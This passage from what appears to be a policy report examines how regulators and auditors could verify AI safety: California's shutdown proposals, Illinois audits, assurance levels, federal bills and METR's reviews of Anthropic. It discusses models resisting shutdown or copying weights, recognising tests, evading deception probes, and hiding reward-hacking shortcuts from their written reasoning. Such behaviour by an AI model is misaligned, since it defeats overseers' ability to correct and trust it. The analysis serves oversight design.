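Newsom issued the order after AI agents had repeatedly broken into other organisations' systems. In it, he also asked for advice on whether the state should place IVOs inside developers' laboratories and require a "kill switch" that an IVO would verify continually. The Government Operations Agency replied in mid-November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names Hadfield as one of the experts.

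The proposals would require large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent assessment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests, assess companies continually and give regulators their unredacted findings.

The governor's summary gives no numerical limits. If the standards contain none either, each IVO would still choose its own pass marks.

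The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state should also consider assigning evaluators to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that the work continues.

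Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, notes that companies would have to prove their compliance. If they could not, a court could bar them from developing further models until they did. This resembles the rule discussed earlier, under which a regulator rejects any system submitted without adequate proof, although here the evidence would presumably be mostly tests and records.

Companies would also have two days to report most safety incidents, down from 15, and would have to report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Another proposal addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Companies would report each quarter how much of their computing power went to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. A cap of, say, 20 per cent would be a formal condition only if the law defined AI research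 tightly enough to stop companies from relabeling it.

None of these proposals is law. At the beginning of December 2026 there was no new bill to enact them, because the legislature was not due to return until 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with legislators. Wiblin notes that Becerra's response endorsed standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers but did not mention the cap.

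A law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. The governor could also call a special session, where a simple majority would be enough, but the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin expects companies that challenge it in court to argue that it restricts free speech, reaches beyond California's borders or allows shutdowns without due process.

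Other legislators have taken up the idea. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would license IVOs nationally and require large developers to use one twice a year. The industry group TechNet has pointed to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers could face incompatible requirements in different states. Illinois, covered in the next section, has gone further than California by requiring annual audits of large developers.

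### Shutdown as a condition that an IVO could check

Of California's proposals, the requirement that companies be able to shut a model down comes closest to a checkable condition for alignment, because accepting shutdown is one part of alignment and a tester can observe whether a system has stopped. According to Wiblin, each company would need a tested shutdown plan and an independent evaluator to check it. The company would also have to look for ways the plan could fail, such as the model resisting or copying its weights to another computer, or an outsider taking over the controls.

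An IVO could check OpenAI's stated halt time of 35 seconds with the random trials described earlier, because stopping one research job causes little disruption. An emergency shutdown of a whole public service is harder to test because it interrupts every customer. Even if a company allowed one full drill a week and all 52 in a year succeeded, the IVO could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that such shutdowns fail less than 5.6 per cent of the time. To make a stronger claim, the IVO would have to examine how the shutdown system works and confirm that every route to the model passes through it.

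In a state-ordered shutdown, the 35 seconds would start only after officials had noticed the danger, judged the evidence and reached someone at the company who could act. A useful standard would therefore measure the company's response time from when the state sends its order, and the IVO would sometimes test this by sending a practice order in the middle of the night.

Copies of the model cause a different problem, because a halt affects only computers that check for permission to continue. The IVO would need to know everywhere the weights are stored and running. It can confirm the locations the company lists, but it can't easily prove that there are no others. A developer that publishes its weights cannot stop the copies that other people have downloaded. The law would have to exempt models with published weights, accept a weaker form of shutdown for them, or in effect forbid publication.

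A good shutdown system works whether or not the model cooperates. This makes it valuable for safety, but a successful shutdown is weak evidence of alignment because even a model inclined to resist would pass. An IVO could report separately whether the shutdown worked and whether the model tried to prevent it, for instance by altering the halt program or starting a copy elsewhere. Only the second result is evidence about the model's alignment, and a model that recognises the drill could distort it.

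Under the proposals, California could order a model shut down if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate the incident. This power would be of little use unless someone had established that the company could shut the model down.

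### Whether competition would weaken the checks

Freedman's case for IVOs is that they separate technical questions from political ones. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and independent experts would determine whether a system met that standard. Scholl quotes Freedman's hope that this would "insulate the facts" from political choices, and replies that evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

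Supporters also argue that the law can keep up with the technology if it leaves technical details to specialists. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told legislators that requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before anyone applied them. This is a good reason to let IVOs revise their tests, but the state could still specify what those tests must establish.

Scholl's main objection is that IVOs would apply the minimum rules the government sets and compete on speed and cost. Credit rating agencies faced similar incentives before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks combined loans into packages and paid government-approved agencies to grade them. If one agency was reluctant to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never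 threatened the agencies' survival.

Customers might not correct this. A building's buyer usually wants a strict fire inspection because they would bear much of the loss in a fire, but a company that buys an AI system may prefer a lenient assessment because much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on others.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is that a regulator can lose its licence if it fails to secure the required outcomes. This can work for late halts, which are frequent enough to count, but it works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose each client of a strict regulator has a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe in a year, and each client of a lax regulator has a one in 100 chance. If each regulator has five clients, the strict one has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years, and the lax one still has a 61 per cent chance. The government could hardly tell them apart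 by results alone, and might learn the difference only after a catastrophe.

Scholl's objection is weaker against SB 813 as enacted than against the 2025 bill. A lenient IVO can't give a developer a certificate or immunity from lawsuits, so developers have less to gain from finding one. The November proposals would increase that incentive again, because an unfavourable assessment could eventually stop a company from developing its next model.

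If the state assigned the evaluators, companies could no longer choose a lenient one. Scholl considers a similar remedy, random assignment, and objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. But IVOs could still compete for work from the state. The agency could have a second IVO retest a sample of systems and give more assignments to organisations that found serious faults others had missed. That would require technical staff at the agency and several capable IVOs. Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every major developer in depth.

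## Illinois's required annual audit and levels of assurance

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that California and New York already imposed transparency and reporting duties on these companies but did not require them to hire an auditor. The audits begin in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this left about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

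### What the auditor examines

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each must write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework".

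The plan deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

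A company has to describe its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, the security of its weights, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

Each year the company must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance. The auditor examines whether the plan covers the ten topics and whether the company followed it. The audit also covers the reports the company must publish when it releases a model and the summaries of internal risks it normally sends to the state every three months.

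One of the audited duties forbids the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company claims that its agent cannot bypass the halt gate, the auditor therefore has a reason to ask for the evidence. But a false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, so the auditor can find that the company complied without establishing that the claim is true.

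The auditor's report must state whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the methods and information used, list conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

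### Passing with a weak plan

The auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would do. Suppose one company promises in its plan that its agents will stop within 60 seconds of a halt order, with at most one late stop in 1,000. A second company promises only to "maintain appropriate means of intervention" and review them once a year. If the first company's agents stop late three times in 1,000, the auditor must report a deviation. The second company passes even if its agents always take ten minutes to stop, as long as it carried out the annual review.

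The penalties give companies another reason to promise little. A company can be fined up to $1 million for first breaking its own plan and up to $3 million for each later violation, but it can't be fined for writing an unambitious plan that covers the ten topics. The maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad published report may matter more.

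Publication also limits how far a company can weaken its plan. Anyone can compare the two companies' halt promises, and a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The first company could still drop its 60-second promise after a bad year, explain that the figure was impractical, and pass the next audit.

### Accountants and model evaluators

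The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. Illinois has no equivalent of California's register of auditors, and the Act does not create a body to admit, inspect or discipline auditors.

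James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company and so have a commercial interest in the subject, describe the likely auditors in an article in The Korea Times. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against written controls, but they would have to build expertise in AI models into their auditing methods. Evaluation groups understand the models, but they test systems and do not usually certify that a company complied with its rules. Many also have research relationships with the developers they would audit.

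According to the article, the Act forbids such relationships, but its text forbids only a financial interest. An unpaid research collaboration might therefore be acceptable, while a large testing contract could be harder to defend. Illinois has not yet said which relationships are allowed.

A joint team could supply both kinds of knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole report and hire subcontractors for specialised work. For the halt order, an accounting firm could check the duty rota and incident records while an evaluation group tested the agent. The lead auditor would still need to know enough about AI to notice when the two sets of findings were inconsistent.

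The article also describes how Chicago's grain merchants came to trust one another's wheat. The city's Board of Trade first defined standard grades, and inspectors then sorted the grain into them. Illinois, by contrast, has required AI audits before anyone has agreed on the standards auditors should apply.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a company from very different amounts of evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level adds to the auditor's access at the previous level, so the auditor takes less on trust. Their estimates of what audits at each level would cost are very rough.

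| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | A partial view inside important systems; samples of logs and computing records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
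| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests and short-notice inspections as well | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

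The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four kinds, and each could affect an audit of the halt order:

- The auditor tests the public agent, but an internal research agent has wider permissions and no gate.
- An engineer changes the gate's settings a week after the test.
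- The agent stops on time, but other agents that it had given work to carry on.
- The company guards its public service well and its weights badly, so a thief could run a copy with no gate at all.

At level 1, the company might let the auditor halt a test copy of its agent at random moments. If the agent always stopped on time, the auditor could report an upper limit on this copy's failure rate, calculated as in the first section. The auditor would also read the halt procedure, but would have to take the company's word that staff follow it and that customers use the same version of the agent.

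At level 2, the auditor would confirm that the tested agent matches the one in use and rerun some of the company's own halt tests. The auditor would also pick past alerts from the logs and ask the staff on duty what they did. This would probably uncover a long delay between an alert and a shutdown, like the one in OpenAI's September incident. The auditor could conclude that the company followed its procedure in the cases examined, but would miss a group of ungated computers outside the sample.

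Level 3 would close most of that gap. The auditors would track how the company used its computing power and compare the jobs running on its machines with the gate's record of permissions. They could then report that no large job had run without a gate. Someone who tampered with the monitoring system might still deceive them.

Level 4 assumes that the company may try to do that. The hardware would supply evidence of what it was running, separate audit teams would check each other's results, and inspectors could visit at short notice. The auditors could then conclude that the company had no hidden copy of the agent that the halt order would not reach, which the IVO in the previous section could not easily establish. Brundage and colleagues compare this with verifying an arms control treaty, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

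They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Level 3 needs a reliable way to account for a company's computing power, which is technically hard, as well as continuous monitoring and much better tools for interpreting what happens inside a model. It also needs accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company, and a body to oversee them. Level 4 adds hardware that can prove what it has run and recording software that has been formally proven correct. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

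The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. It requires the audit to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may rule out the lightest checks, because some professions would not call a level 1 engagement an audit. However, the Act gives the auditor access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work and doesn't mention staff or systems, so a company could dispute whether the auditor may conduct interviews or test the agent. The report must describe the auditor's methods, which would let an informed reader at least estimate the level.

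The scale mainly measures how hard it would be for a company to mislead its auditor. However, even an honest company with excellent records cannot tell an auditor what it does not know about its own model, and a model can mislead them both. Auditors at level 2 would look for signs that a model deliberately underperforms in tests, and those at level 3 would study its internal activity. But Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques.

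### What the AEF-1 standard leaves out

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which an outside group evaluates a system. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe it as a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. An evaluator who tests the halt order could use the checklist to show that the developer provided suitable access to the agent and its documentation.

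An evaluator can meet AEF-1 without access to the development process, the underlying software code or the people who built the system. This may be enough for a report on how an agent behaved in a test, but an Illinois auditor would need more because they have to determine whether people followed a plan.

Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to check whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. In a "comprehension audit", an independent auditor would pick an important piece of work, such as the gate, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain why output must end within 55 seconds, work on the gate and any release that depended on it would stop until somebody could. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

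Under the proposal, staff should have a deep understanding of a system's design, its code and the process that produced it, but they don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can reliably do that yet. The engineers could pass by explaining the gate perfectly while knowing little about why the agent behind it behaves as it does.

### The case for auditing procedures

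An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the right person approved a release, and whether anyone answered an alert. Much of this resembles work that accountants do in other industries. The audit also covers models that a company uses only internally, which a test of the public product would miss.

An annual audit suits a company's procedures better than its models. Brundage and colleagues note that findings about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change its settings, tools or safeguards. A company's management and safety culture change more slowly, so findings about them are more likely to hold months later. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits of these slower-changing areas with automated monitoring of the systems and extra reviews after major changes.

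However, a company can follow every procedure and still release a misaligned model. If its plan requires 50 alignment tests, and the model recognises all 50 as tests and behaves well on them, the auditor will correctly report that the company ran the tests and acted on the results. Customers may take the report as evidence that the model is safe, although the auditor never assessed its safety.

How much the audit reveals about the model depends on what the company put in its plan. If the plan contains a formal condition, such as no more than one late stop in 1,000 under a stated test, an audit of the procedure also has to determine whether the agent met that condition. If the plan is vague, the auditor has little to check besides paperwork. Procedural audits would therefore be far more useful if a public authority set minimum conditions that every plan had to contain.

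### Two federal bills on outside evaluators

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the main bill before Congress. It grew out of the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July. It would require an annual compliance audit in nearly the same words as Illinois's law, but an under secretary of commerce would have the power to set minimum requirements for the plans.

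Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would also have to retain an independent verification organization, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their plans and safeguards were adequate. The second company's vague halt promise could pass the compliance audit but fail this assessment. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law and lets the assessments change with the technology.

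The bill's definition of adequate is weak as a formal condition. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would probably bring $20 billion of benefits but had a one in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. A public limit on the probability of catastrophe, like the δ that Levy and Perl propose, could rule it out.

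The bill is stricter about the organisations that check developers. An organisation would need official approval of its methods and independence, and would report at least every six months to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The under secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce its findings. It would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. Regulators could therefore remove a lax assessor before a catastrophe occurred. But the bill would also protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so deterring lax assessments would depend mostly on the threat of losing the licence.

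Anthropic circulated a weaker alternative, which became public on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. They would periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it, but only a federal judge could order a halt.

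Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Bullock as saying that the draft's main weaknesses are that it grants almost no rule-making powers and a more limited power to shut models down. Bullock added that these are the two powers a president hostile to a particular company could most easily abuse, which is some reason to limit them. The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information.

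Both bills would override state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would displace some state rules on outside evaluation. After criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to revise the wording so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz reproduces his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The FRONTIER Act's override directly targets laws like Illinois's, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

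Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act became law that month, existing large developers would have to hire their first federal compliance auditors by December 2027, a few weeks before the Illinois requirement begins.

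## METR's reviews of Anthropic's claims about alignment

In 2026 outside evaluators could examine leading AI developers in depth only if the companies gave them access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited the non-profit evaluator METR to review several of its safety claims, including one about alignment. METR's staff knew the subject well and were willing to criticise the company, but the alignment claim was not based on a formal condition.

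### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about the 186-page document, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

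The argument about misalignment is a safety case, mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment throughout its behaviour. If a model is misaligned after all, Anthropic expects its safeguards to help. These include monitoring of internal use, restricted computing environments, code review and protection of model weights.

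Four pieces of evidence support the claim that no severe, pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. They are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic says each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that overall it is "very unlikely".

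Four moderate arguments may not add up to a strong one if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each piece of evidence is four times as likely to appear if a model has no hidden misalignment as if it has some. Four independent pieces would reduce the probability of hidden misalignment from 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But if all four relied on tests that the model recognised, they might count for no more than one piece, which would reduce the probability only to 20 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

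An authority would struggle to turn "somewhat unlikely" into a pass mark. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra concludes that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence, much as scientists do when a field has no settled methods.

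### METR's October review

On 20 October, METR published its review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on the company's account of its own tests. A year earlier, Anthropic had given METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). More documents would still not have ruled out deception. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not be robust if a developer tried to game a review.

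Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July 2026. However, it attributed the models' safety mostly to their limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a long, complicated plan without being noticed is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever it is trying to do. This is a reason to think the model is safe for now, but little evidence that it is aligned. The argument also weakens as models become more capable.

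Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. A certifying body could not responsibly issue an alignment certificate on that basis, even if it agreed that using the models was acceptable. It could at most certify that a particular model lacked certain dangerous abilities when last tested.

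The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR has also tested that safeguard directly. According to *Updates*, METR's list of publications, a staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI in October, with similar results. The tester tries to get a forbidden action past the monitor, and anyone can tell whether the attempt succeeded. That makes the monitor a much better candidate for a formal condition than the model's intentions. For example, an authority could require the monitor to catch at least 99 of 100 attacks chosen by an outside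 team, though the figure would apply only to attacks like the ones the team had tried.

### The redacted evidence in November

METR released two more publications on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public risk report "overall understates" how much research was accelerating.

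Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

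The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave much less weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. It also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and might exaggerate real improvement.

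This matters for the October review because METR's main reason for calling the misalignment risk low was the models' limited capabilities. If reaching a dangerous level would have taken a year at the old rate, it would take about six months at twice that rate. A certificate that relied on limited capabilities would have to expire correspondingly sooner.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about acceleration. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways, which makes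 the redactions a bigger problem because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

| Claim | What an outside reader can examine | What the reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from misalignment was low in July | Anthropic's public argument and METR's criticism of it | Examples that appear only in the internal report |
| Models are improving about twice as fast | METR's estimate, its margin of error and the trend in the index | The scores of models nobody outside can test |
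| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's conclusion and its description of what is missing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk METR was studying. But it does not rule out letting another independent group see the same evidence in confidence and repeat the analysis, which would give the public a check on METR without giving competitors the details.

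Cotra sees published evidence as the main way to judge evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't distinguish a careful investigation from a friendly one. METR has described some of the compromises it made in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies. It did not contest every redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

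### Comparing the access a claim needs with the access evaluators get

Even full disclosure of Anthropic's tests would not have settled whether its models were aligned, because an aligned model and a misaligned one can give the same answers. Seth and Sankarapu, of the AI lab Lexsi Labs, apply this problem to law and policy. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain ability, or measure its bias or robustness, but argue that these tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objective or isn't deceptive.

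They reviewed 21 governance instruments, including binding laws, voluntary guidelines and, for comparison, a vetoed Californian bill. For each one, they compared the level of access its claims presuppose with the highest level that independent evaluators routinely get. Their scale starts with a system's outputs, then adds documents, partial access to its internals, full white-box access and, at the top, access embedded in the state.

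Seth and Sankarapu rate an instrument green if evaluators already have the access they need, amber if they have too little but a controlled-access arrangement could provide the rest, and red if a claim needs a kind of access that evaluators do not yet use on any scale. Of the seven instruments they discuss in detail, none gets a clear green for all its claims. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is amber, and California's SB 53 is red.

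These ratings involve considerable judgement. The summary table lists the same kinds of evidence, outputs and documents, for Article 55 and SB 53, but SB 53 gets the worse rating because Seth and Sankarapu interpret its claims about catastrophic capabilities as needing evidence from inside the model. A lawyer might reply that the statute requires only disclosure, and a company can disclose its tests without such evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say they are measuring whether anyone could verify the claims, not whether a company has complied with the law. They report that their overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed ratings.

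Their measure of evaluators' access comes from voluntary agreements made in 2024 and 2025 and leaves out special arrangements, so it would exclude METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. Some of the amber ratings could improve if such access became routine, but METR's experience suggests that access alone is not enough. Its staff saw a great deal of internal data and still had significant uncertainty about what it meant.

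### Evidence from inside a model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws should limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry, and that developers should extend their voluntary access agreements to cover three kinds of evidence from a model's internals.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes internally, called activations. Researchers record the activations during answers they know to be honest or deceptive, then find the weights that best separate the two groups. In activation patching, they copy some activations from one run into another and see whether the answer changes, which tests whether those activations affect the model's behaviour. They can also compare a model before and after a stage of training to find out what the training changed.

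Seth and Sankarapu cite some of the best results for probes. In one study, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of strategically deceptive answers in realistic tests of concealment, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. In another, a model's internal tendency to refuse a request dropped sharply just before it began its answer, which nobody could have seen from the output. In a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools did substantially better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

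When deception is rare, even an accurate probe can flag mostly honest answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive answers but also flags 1 per cent of honest ones. Among a million answers, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. An investigator could use these flags to choose which answers to examine, but a certifying body could not treat each one as a failure.

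The probe also has to be trained on examples of deception. Researchers can create these by instructing a model to deceive or building a situation that encourages it to, but a model with an objective of its own might represent that objective differently. A probe that worked on the staged examples could then fail to detect the model's own objective.

Results for more ambitious methods are weaker. Sparse autoencoders are meant to break a model's activity down into thousands of separate concepts, so that researchers can look for a dangerous one without knowing in advance what it is. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which these tools did worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and one in which they did worse than random baselines. Networks can store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that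 evidence from a model's internals is necessary for the strongest claims but not yet sufficient. They propose a pilot, which is a sensible scale given the quality of the evidence.

### What happens when training acts on the measure

Developers sometimes look for misalignment in a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working through a problem. Before taking a shortcut, such as writing code that handles only the tests it has to pass, a model often writes down its plan to do so. An authority could therefore count how often such plans appear in the reasoning and set a limit.

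Such a limit can fail if training also penalises the mentions. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning in 150 of them. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for every shortcut it mentions there. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or just to mention fewer of them. In the second case, it could still take 200 shortcuts but mention only 60, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 50 to 140.

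This model would easily qualify for a certificate that required openly discussed shortcuts to fall by half. Before the penalty, the number of these shortcuts was a useful but incomplete sign of what the model was doing. Afterwards, a low count could mean either that the model was behaving well or that it was taking shortcuts without discussing them, and nobody could tell which from the count alone.

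The same could happen with a probe. If a developer trained a model not to set off a deception probe, the model might become more honest, or it might deceive in ways the probe did not detect. An authority that relied on either measure would also need to require the developer to keep that measure out of training and an auditor to check the training records. The developer's promise would not be enough, because the developer could let the measure into training by accident.

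Anthropic has had a related problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the *Anthropic Risk Report* includes among its topics the exposure of models' reasoning to "grading pressure", the same kind of influence. Readers need to know which models were affected, and how much of their training had this fault, to judge how much weight to give the written reasoning.

### Auditing what the staff understand

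A developer's staff can answer questions about training only if they know what happened during it, and AI systems now do much of that work. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work. "Leading" means that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. A person can supervise, correct and approve a result without understanding it in detail. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

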